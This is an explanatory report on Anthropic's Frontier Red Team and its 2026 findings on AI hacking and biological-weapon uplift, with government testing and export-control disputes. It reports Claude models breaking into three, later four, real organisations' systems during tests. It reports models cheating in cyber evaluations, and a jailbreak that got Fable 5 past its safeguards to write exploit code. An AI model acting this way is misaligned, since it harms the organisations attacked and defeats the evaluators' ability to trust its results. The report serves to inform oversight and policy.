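# Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its findings on AI capabilities that matter to national security

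## What is the Frontier Red Team, and which governments does it work with?

The Frontier Red Team is a small research group inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. It tests how capable AI models are in areas that matter to national security, chiefly hacking, biology and working for long periods without a human, and it publishes much of what it finds. Anthropic describes the team's mission as "producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defenses against them". The team's page listed 38 posts in late 2026. Several of the newest covered defensive work, including a vulnerability scanner that open-source projects can sign up for and a project that used Claude to prove security properties of more than 100 code libraries.

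Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. In ordinary computer security, a red team simulates attacks on its own organisation. In *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team, describes a different job, which is to protect society from the company's own products by learning what they can do before those abilities become dangerous.

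Graham has held the post since November 2022, according to Graham (2025), a CV filed with the US Congress, and before that spent two years as the British prime minister's lead adviser on AI. Anthropic made its red-teaming method public in July 2023 in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Specialists first define a threat model: which information is dangerous, how the pieces combine to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers must be to matter. They then spend 100 hours or more with the model, learning to get the most out of it. Researchers turn these lessons into automated tests that they can rerun on every later model. A six-month trial in biology led Anthropic to warn that models might present national security risks within two or three years if nobody acted. The company said it was briefing governments and other laboratories, and called for new, impartial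 third parties to carry out such evaluations.

The team has stayed small. Schechner's profile in The Wall Street Journal reported 11 people in December 2024, and Goldman reported about 15 in September 2025. Graham's CV from December 2025 lists 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. The team started its own blog, red.anthropic.com, in August 2025. Anthropic modelled the blog on the informal updates of its other research teams and aimed it at policymakers, civil society and AI researchers. Its posts range from hacking competitions to Project Vend, in which Claude managed a small shop in the company's office.

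The team sits in Anthropic's Policy organisation, under the co-founder Jack Clark, while the company's other safety and security teams report to its technical leadership. For 2026 the team took up work on self-improving, highly autonomous systems, especially those that can act on the physical world, according to Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*. Recruits build such systems to study them, and then build defensive agents to detect or outcompete them.

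### How a test result changes the safeguards

Much of the team's testing is about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A model that recites a textbook accurately may give no uplift, because people can already read the textbook in a library. To measure uplift, researchers give one group the model and another only the internet, set both the same task and compare their grades.

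Anthropic uses the team's results to apply its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities it may have. The policy sets capability thresholds and calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches one, or once the company can no longer rule out that it has. Before a release, the team tests the model and the company compares the results with the thresholds. If the model is clearly below them, existing protections suffice. If not, Anthropic must tighten security around the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and block more kinds of request. Goldman reported that the team's assessments led to the first such step in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, a step the company described as "precautionary and provisional".

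Anthropic sets these thresholds and can change them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons.

The team's broadest early assessment was *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025), which covered a year of work across four model releases and described "early warning" signs of rapid progress. Models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and expert knowledge in parts of biology. They still fell short of the level at which Anthropic would consider the risk to national security substantially elevated, partly because an attack also requires equipment, hands-on skill and physical materials. But Anthropic added that its models were getting closer to the Level 3 threshold, and its reassurance was outdated within two months, when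 Opus 4 followed.

### The government partners

Two government bodies test Anthropic's models before release: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This testing began under voluntary agreements. Anthropic used their tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, to help decide which safety level the model needed. Before the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards.

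The amount of this work made public varies. AISI has published its own incident report on its testing of Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model. The public knows of CAISI's favourable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards through Anthropic's description of it. CAISI does publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Senator Budd's office praised that work in its *CAISI Letter* (2026). The letter also cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June 2026 that the White House was reining in CAISI.

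Testing for nuclear risk is arranged differently because most of what a tester would need to know is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, does the red teaming itself in a classified environment, checking what Claude knows that bears on nuclear and radiological risk. Anthropic explained how it had approached risk in other fields, and the NNSA adapted that approach. Goldman reported that the models could not reveal sensitive nuclear information. The NNSA and Anthropic later built a tool that flags worrying nuclear conversations. Outsiders have to take the classified result on trust, but the NNSA, which vouches for it, does not sell the model.

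The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another Department of Energy institution, worked with Anthropic on defence. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* examines whether Claude could speed up adversary emulation, in which defenders re-enact a particular attack on their own network, fix the weaknesses it exposes and repeat it to check the fixes. PNNL's researchers built a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and other software that let a model act over many steps, to turn plain-language instructions into chains of actions on a network. In the summer of 2025, they used it to run Claude Sonnet 4 on a high-fidelity water treatment plant simulation that the laboratory runs for the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

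PNNL estimated that reconstructing the attack took three hours instead of several weeks. The post gives no timed comparison with human experts, so the saving rests on the laboratory's judgement of how long its staff would have needed. The researchers had also written some of the tools in advance. Still, the saving would be large even if the estimate were well off. In one run, a tool the researchers had supplied failed, and Claude used another known technique to achieve the same result. Anthropic provided the model and PNNL the plant, and Anthropic said that neither could have run the experiment alone.

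### The disputes of 2026

Anthropic's relations with other parts of the US government were much worse. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) recounts that in late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company let the Pentagon put its technology to "all lawful uses". He then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that American companies rarely receive. *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed an account, which Reuters could not verify, that by April the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and signals intelligence arm, was using Claude Mythos Preview despite the resulting ban. Anthropic had kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability.

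On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted defenders. On June 12, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

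The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. It called the technique narrow and objected that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The first statement did not mention the exploit code.

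Anthropic argued in its defence that the bypass gave attackers no new capability. It reported that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also reported that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That finding seems at odds with the order, which another part of the government had thought urgent enough to impose without notice.

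The government restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear which changes had met the Commerce Department's concerns, particularly over access by foreign nationals. The order had also affected the NSA, as Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported. The agency's red teams lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders, Defense One (2026) explained. By the end, Anthropic had promised designated agencies earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work beside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests.

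Anthropic did not mention the Frontier Red Team in either statement. The dispute was over safeguards, and the company has a separate safeguards team under its technical leadership.

The second dispute is closer to the team's own work. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption. The news alarmed the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, "voluntary" is no longer a good description of government testing.

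On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded in a joint statement. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. According to the companies, the flaws posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards or made clear whether the flaws weaken them or break them outright.

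The two companies did not say which of their researchers made the discoveries. Anthropic's could plausibly have come from the Frontier Red Team, since the company published an earlier set of attacks under the team's name in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). None of the accounts of the dispute confirms this inference.

### Can a company's own team be trusted to report?

The Frontier Red Team works for the company whose products it tests and sits among that company's policy staff, which gives it reasons to shade its results in either direction. An alarming result supports the case for regulation and advertises how powerful the product is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of frightening lawmakers into rules that would hurt rivals, which Amodei called "an outrageous lie". *Anthropic calls for industry-wide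 AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) reports that Graham joined the regulation debate in July 2026 by calling for such standards. A reassuring result lets a model ship on time and without costly restrictions. In March 2025, Anthropic listed as a benefit of the team's work that it "helps us move faster, not slower".

Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the team's placement probably gives Anthropic leverage in Washington and that its safety talk "doubles as strategy". Clark replied that the placement was deliberate, because the team exists to produce evidence for public debate as well as for the company. Clark expected the work to eventually enlarge the AI market but called safety the primary motive. Motives are hard to check from outside, and Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, proposed watching whether the company puts its business second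 when its policy team raises a legitimate security concern.

Anthropic's better answer is that the team publishes its work and outsiders test the same models. Some of what the team publishes is embarrassing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published under the team's label in July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. But publication is a limited safeguard, because the team's hardest hacking tests have never been published. Clark trusts those tests because keeping them unpublished stops anyone from gaming them, but it also stops outsiders from rerunning them.

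The July disclosure also shows why outsiders matter. Anthropic began that review only after OpenAI had admitted a similar incident, and its search of about 141,000 transcripts left some out. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the gap in August while assembling records to share with METR, an independent evaluation group, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including all of the Frontier Red Team's, and found no other incidents as serious.

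## How good have the models become at hacking, and do outsiders agree?

In early 2025 the team could still measure Claude's hacking ability with exercises written for students. The team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program and retrieves a hidden string to prove the break-in worked. On Intercode, a public set made for high school competitions, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of the challenges to nearly all of them within a year. On Cybench, another public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, while Anthropic's best model of a year earlier had solved about 5%. Answers to public challenges may have been in the models' training data, so Anthropic wrote its own challenges, and the results convinced it that the improvement was real. The team also entered Claude in competitions for human hackers during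 2025, and it often finished in the top 25%.

In a real intrusion, the attacker has to explore a network and break into one machine after another. The team worked with Carnegie Mellon University to test whether models could do this on simulated networks of about 50 machines. The models succeeded only with Incalmo, a toolkit that one of the team's researchers had developed with academic partners and that let a model act by giving simple instructions. With it, Claude and other models reproduced an attack much like a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency. Human experts had therefore supplied part of the skill, though Anthropic expected later models to need less of that help.

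### The Mythos Preview study

By April 2026, the old exercises were too easy. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge on the first attempt, according to the technical report Anthropic published with the model (cited in Rathod, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains that the model was near the maximum on most of the team's benchmarks, so they could no longer measure how capable it was. It also raises the concern that many benchmarks require a model to reproduce a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could abuse) that someone has already found and described, so the model may get the answer right by recalling it.

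The team therefore had the model look for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown even to the software's makers. The model can't have learned these from its training text, and the makers can fix any it finds.

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, with a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once. To keep the copies from finding the same bug, they gave each a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain something interesting. Each copy read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it and wrote a report. Another copy then judged whether the bug was real and important. Human specialists checked the most serious reports before the team sent them to the software's maintainers.

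Most of the bugs in the study are errors in how programs handle memory, partly because automatic tools can confirm these. All 112 such bugs that the older Claude Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real. Logic flaws, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, have no equally reliable check, so the team's findings there depend more on human judgement.

The biggest change was in exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, starting from flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 and partly succeeded in 29 more cases. In another test, the team ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the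 third step once, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets. Although only about one run in 700 gave Mythos Preview full control, a company can easily run a model 7,000 times.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and attributed the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This suggests that the model considerably increases what non-experts can do, though it is an anecdote and not a controlled comparison.

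The team also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Security researchers call such flaws N-days, meaning that the makers have disclosed and fixed them but many machines do not yet have the fix. The model picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40.

Carlini and colleagues also reported failures. The model found many Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux attacks started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. It also failed to build a working attack on a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it did find a 17-year-old flaw and write an exploit that gave an outsider on the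 internet complete control of a server, with no human help after the first request. The usual defences happened not to cover that code.

### What a discovery costs

The oldest flaw in the study was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash a machine remotely, but not to take it over. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

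The team made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000, or less than $20 each on average. Anyone who wanted the 27-year-old bug would have had to pay for the whole search, so its fair price is much nearer $20,000 than $50. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, each cost at most about $500, though the average finding was less valuable than the 27-year-old bug, which the team considered the most critical. The $20,000 covers only running the model, and Anthropic also had to pay specialists to check reports.

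### How can readers check secret flaws?

More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no fix when the study appeared. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so the team withheld them, and readers had to take most of the findings on trust.

Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The team calculated that if that rate held for the remaining reports, it had over a thousand more critical flaws still to disclose. But the 198 may not be representative, because the team sent its most serious reports to human reviewers first.

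The team also published hashes of more than a dozen reports and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. The same document always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can write a different document that matches it. The team promised to release each document when the disclosure process ended, at most 135 days after it reported the flaw to the maker. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and compare it with the one published in April. A match proves that the team had that exact document in April. Readers still have to judge from the document whether the flaw is serious, and the hashes provide no evidence for the thousands of findings that weren't hashed.

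Anthropic gave the model first to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could start fixing software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic later reported that they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a vulnerability protects users only once a maintainer writes a fix and they install it. The team's scanner for open-source projects is meant to bring the same kind of search to more maintainers. The team also uses formal verification to write proofs about code libraries, which can rule out a whole class of flaw, as no search can.

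Of the team's big results, outsiders can most easily judge the one in cryptography. In April, Mythos Preview found mistakes in how widely used cryptography libraries implemented sound methods. The team's July 2026 report on cryptographic weaknesses described an attack on a method itself. The method was HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Mythos Preview found it while working with one researcher, in 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack for others to check. PostQuantum.com reported in September that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

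### Harder benchmarks

Zero-day counts are hard to compare across models because no two searches are alike. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on three tests hard enough to show differences between the best models again. Academic researchers led the work on two of the tests.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 fixed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. It has 16 steps between triggering a flaw and running any code the attacker likes, graded by software without a human or AI judge. Mythos Preview reached the top step on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the same scaffold, although one did on 2 flaws with a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, then gave every transcript to the researchers, who verified the results.

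These were old flaws, so memorised answers are again a concern, but one case is evidence against memorisation. The known public exploits for a 2023 flaw worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost always. Seunghyun Lee, who co-wrote the benchmark, had once privately discussed the plan it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

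ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, covers 898 already-fixed flaws in a wider range of software. Each model gets two hours per flaw, and in the basic version the researchers switch off some of the software's defences, which makes the task easier than a real attack. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if they include cases in which the model got in through a different flaw from the intended one.

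SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop, measures how much models can steal from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The team used 12 contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended, and let the models attack simulated copies. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. The total has doubled every 0.7 months among Anthropic's recent models. With only 12 contracts, though, the totals depend heavily on how much money each one held, and Mythos Preview leads largely because it was the only model to exploit all 12.

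### Do outsiders agree?

Outsiders agree on the main point. AISI counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps it has seen. The research organisation Epoch AI, which combines hacking benchmarks into a single index, also found a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. It said some observers had missed this because, in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on benchmarks that both had nearly maxed out. The difference became visible only with tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI's conclusion is not wholly independent, since Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on both of those tests and Epoch AI also cites Anthropic's own studies.

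It is less clear that the model was irreplaceable. The security firm Aisle claimed in June that its AI agents already outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Axios added that researchers could find many of the same bugs without such models. Aisle has a commercial interest in the comparison, as Anthropic does, but the April study itself partly supports Aisle, because it notes that an independent company had got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with human guidance. Skilled people with good tools can apparently get some of the same results from a weaker model. Mythos Preview was distinctive because it could do the whole job without them, which matters most for attackers who lack those skills. Its lead was also short, as Axios reported that by late June OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was beating even the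 newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

Cheating is a problem for all these scores because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in cyber evaluations, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) described similar findings by the security firm Irregular. The newer benchmarks include safeguards against this: ExploitBench scans transcripts for signs of cheating, and ExploitGym's main score counts only attacks through the intended flaw.

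### GLM-5.3 and the spread of hacking ability

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. By September, the team thought this had happened, and gave as its example GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

Z.ai itself considered GLM-5.3 risky. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments, but wrote in *GLM-5.3* that its hacking ability grew faster than expected. The model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training.

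*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's own tests. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse were weak.

Anthropic was testing a competitor's product here, but other testers confirm that GLM-5.3 is unusually strong for an open-weight model. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported. In tests by Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese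 AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Outside evaluations give less support to the idea that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both estimates could be right if GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but further behind at other parts of an attack. AISI saw such a pattern in GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks across a network. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put that model level with Opus 4.6, which could hardly write exploits. On either estimate, GLM-5.3 was a large step up from GLM-5.2 in about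 two months.

Models less capable than Mythos Preview can also be dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so for a short time anyone can study the flaw while most browsers still have it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but they can respond by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and updating users' browsers.

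Another difference, according to Joshua Saxe in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, is that a criminal who uses a company's model leaves a record of targets and methods on that company's computers, while someone running an open-weight model privately does not. Saxe thinks the fear of exposure had held many attackers back. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were making the dispute over access to Mythos irrelevant. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

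The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has been more sceptical. According to 4o4-ai's summary, Lambert argued after the Mythos announcement that critics of open models overlooked an attacker's need for computing power and good tools as well as the downloaded weights. When GLM-5.3 launched, Lambert called it "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities", in a comment that traeai reproduced. But in October Lambert objected that few serious attacks had followed.

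On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, some built on cheap open models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The report partly supports Lambert, because the centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Lambert's view is harder to reconcile with the FBI's warning of 5 December, reported by Newsweek, that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

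## Could the models help someone make a biological weapon?

The team can't check a biological weapon by building one, so it has to rely on less direct evidence than it does for hacking, where it can run an attack against a copy of the software. Researchers have tested what the models know about biology, how much they improve written plans, and whether they help beginners succeed in a laboratory. The models have done well on knowledge and increasingly well on planning, but the largest public laboratory trial found no significant benefit.

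Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), posted under the team's label, gives two reasons for focusing on biology. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and the equipment and materials for biological work have become cheaper and easier to get. The team considers an AI-assisted attack unlikely but potentially catastrophic.

### What do the models know?

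In the 2023 trial project, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning Claude through an interface without the usual monitoring. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, but seldom did in most areas. Larger models did better. The company judged that the help an attacker would get was probably small but growing fast.

By March 2025 the team had standard tests to compare Claude with experts, including one from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on fixing problems in virology experiments. Within a year, Claude's performance on that test rose from below the level of world-class virologists to comfortably above it, even though the experts had answered questions in their own specialities. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also beat experts on cloning workflows, which involve planning how to copy and combine pieces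 of DNA. It came close to them in understanding laboratory protocols and working with DNA and protein sequences, but was still worse at interpreting scientific figures.

A model's test score doesn't show how well a novice can use its knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured this with biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with only the internet got about 5% right, and those with models got over 17%, roughly 3.4 times as many. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of the odds of a right answer, which is larger than the ratio of accuracies. Even with a model, novices got more than four in five answers wrong, and models gave them no advantage on one virology test with long written answers.

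### Can they help with a plan?

For its March 2025 assessment, the team ran small trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Some participants were Anthropic employees and others came from Sepal AI, an outside company. The comparison groups had only the internet. In the groups given a model, the Sepal AI participants used preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including one designed to refuse less often, and the employees used another preview version or the released Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

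The groups with Claude seemed to do better, so the team reported some uplift for novices. But even the best plan written with a model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Some experts who probed the model directly saw improved knowledge of parts of the work, while others thought its plans had too many critical failures to succeed. The team concluded that its models could not reliably guide a malicious novice. The trials were small, and Anthropic's employees are hardly typical novices, since they presumably know how to get good answers from Claude.

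A plan can score much higher and still fail, because every essential part has to be right. If a plan has ten essential parts, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan is right about 11% of the time. Raising each part to 90% roughly triples that, to about 35%, though the plan would still usually fail. Counting critical failures is therefore more informative than an average score.

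In trials with the Claude 4 models, which the team described that September, participants had up to two days to draft a full plan. One group had basic internet resources. The other also had Claude without its safeguards, which the team had removed so it could measure the most the model could do. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the main stages. Participants with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

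*How to solve AI biosecurity* gives the uplift from Opus 4 as 2.53, meaning that people with the model performed about two and a half times as well as those without it. The ratio doesn't measure how good the plans were. Scores out of 100 could have been 10 without the model and about 25 with it, or 38 without it and about 96 with it, and only the second pair would suggest nearly complete plans.

The same article treats the result as enough to trigger AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic more cautiously said it had not shown that Opus 4 crossed the capability threshold, but that the model's improved results meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, that doubt was enough to trigger the level. In May 2025 Anthropic therefore added filters that check users' requests and the model's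 answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. The company made this decision using evidence from the team.

Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are imperfect proxies. They leave out access to materials, an attacker's persistence, and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye when a reaction is ready.

### Do they help in a laboratory?

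In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It found no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which led the company to suspect that tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than many people thought. The trial was too small and its tasks too easy to settle the matter, so Anthropic co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

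The research organisation Active Site ran that study in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

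Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The success rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, and dividing the first by the second gives an uplift ratio of 0.79, so the group with models did slightly worse. But because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

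The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The work proved much harder, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, more people with models reached the stage. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold uplift, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main analysis, which they had registered in advance.

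Between the second week and the last, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor, so tacit knowledge was apparently a smaller barrier for that task than they had assumed.

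In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND found another reason for the poor results by going through participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked closely at whether participants chose the right materials from a supplied set, a decision that required no manual skill. The original study had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

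Only 29 of the 56 participants used both the right materials and a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% of all participants. The 41% may overstate how often the whole group would have succeeded with the right start, because those who chose badly might also have been less skilled in the lab. Still, bad advice from the models was clearly part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and gave better answers to badly written questions. Their study tested the newer models' advice but did not repeat the trial with new participants, so it is unknown how much more a beginner would now achieve.

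High test scores can therefore exaggerate the danger. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may ask the wrong thing and fail to notice a wrong answer. The trial's participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, advantages a real attacker might lack. But the trial can't show that today's models are safe, since it tested models from mid-2025 and later models avoid some of their errors. It also covered only novices, and a trained biologist might get much more from the same model.

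Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already warned that treating the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive. One success in chemistry is weak evidence about biology, but the reanalysis supports their broader point that people had blamed too much on a lack of hands-on skill.

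### The August 2026 risk report

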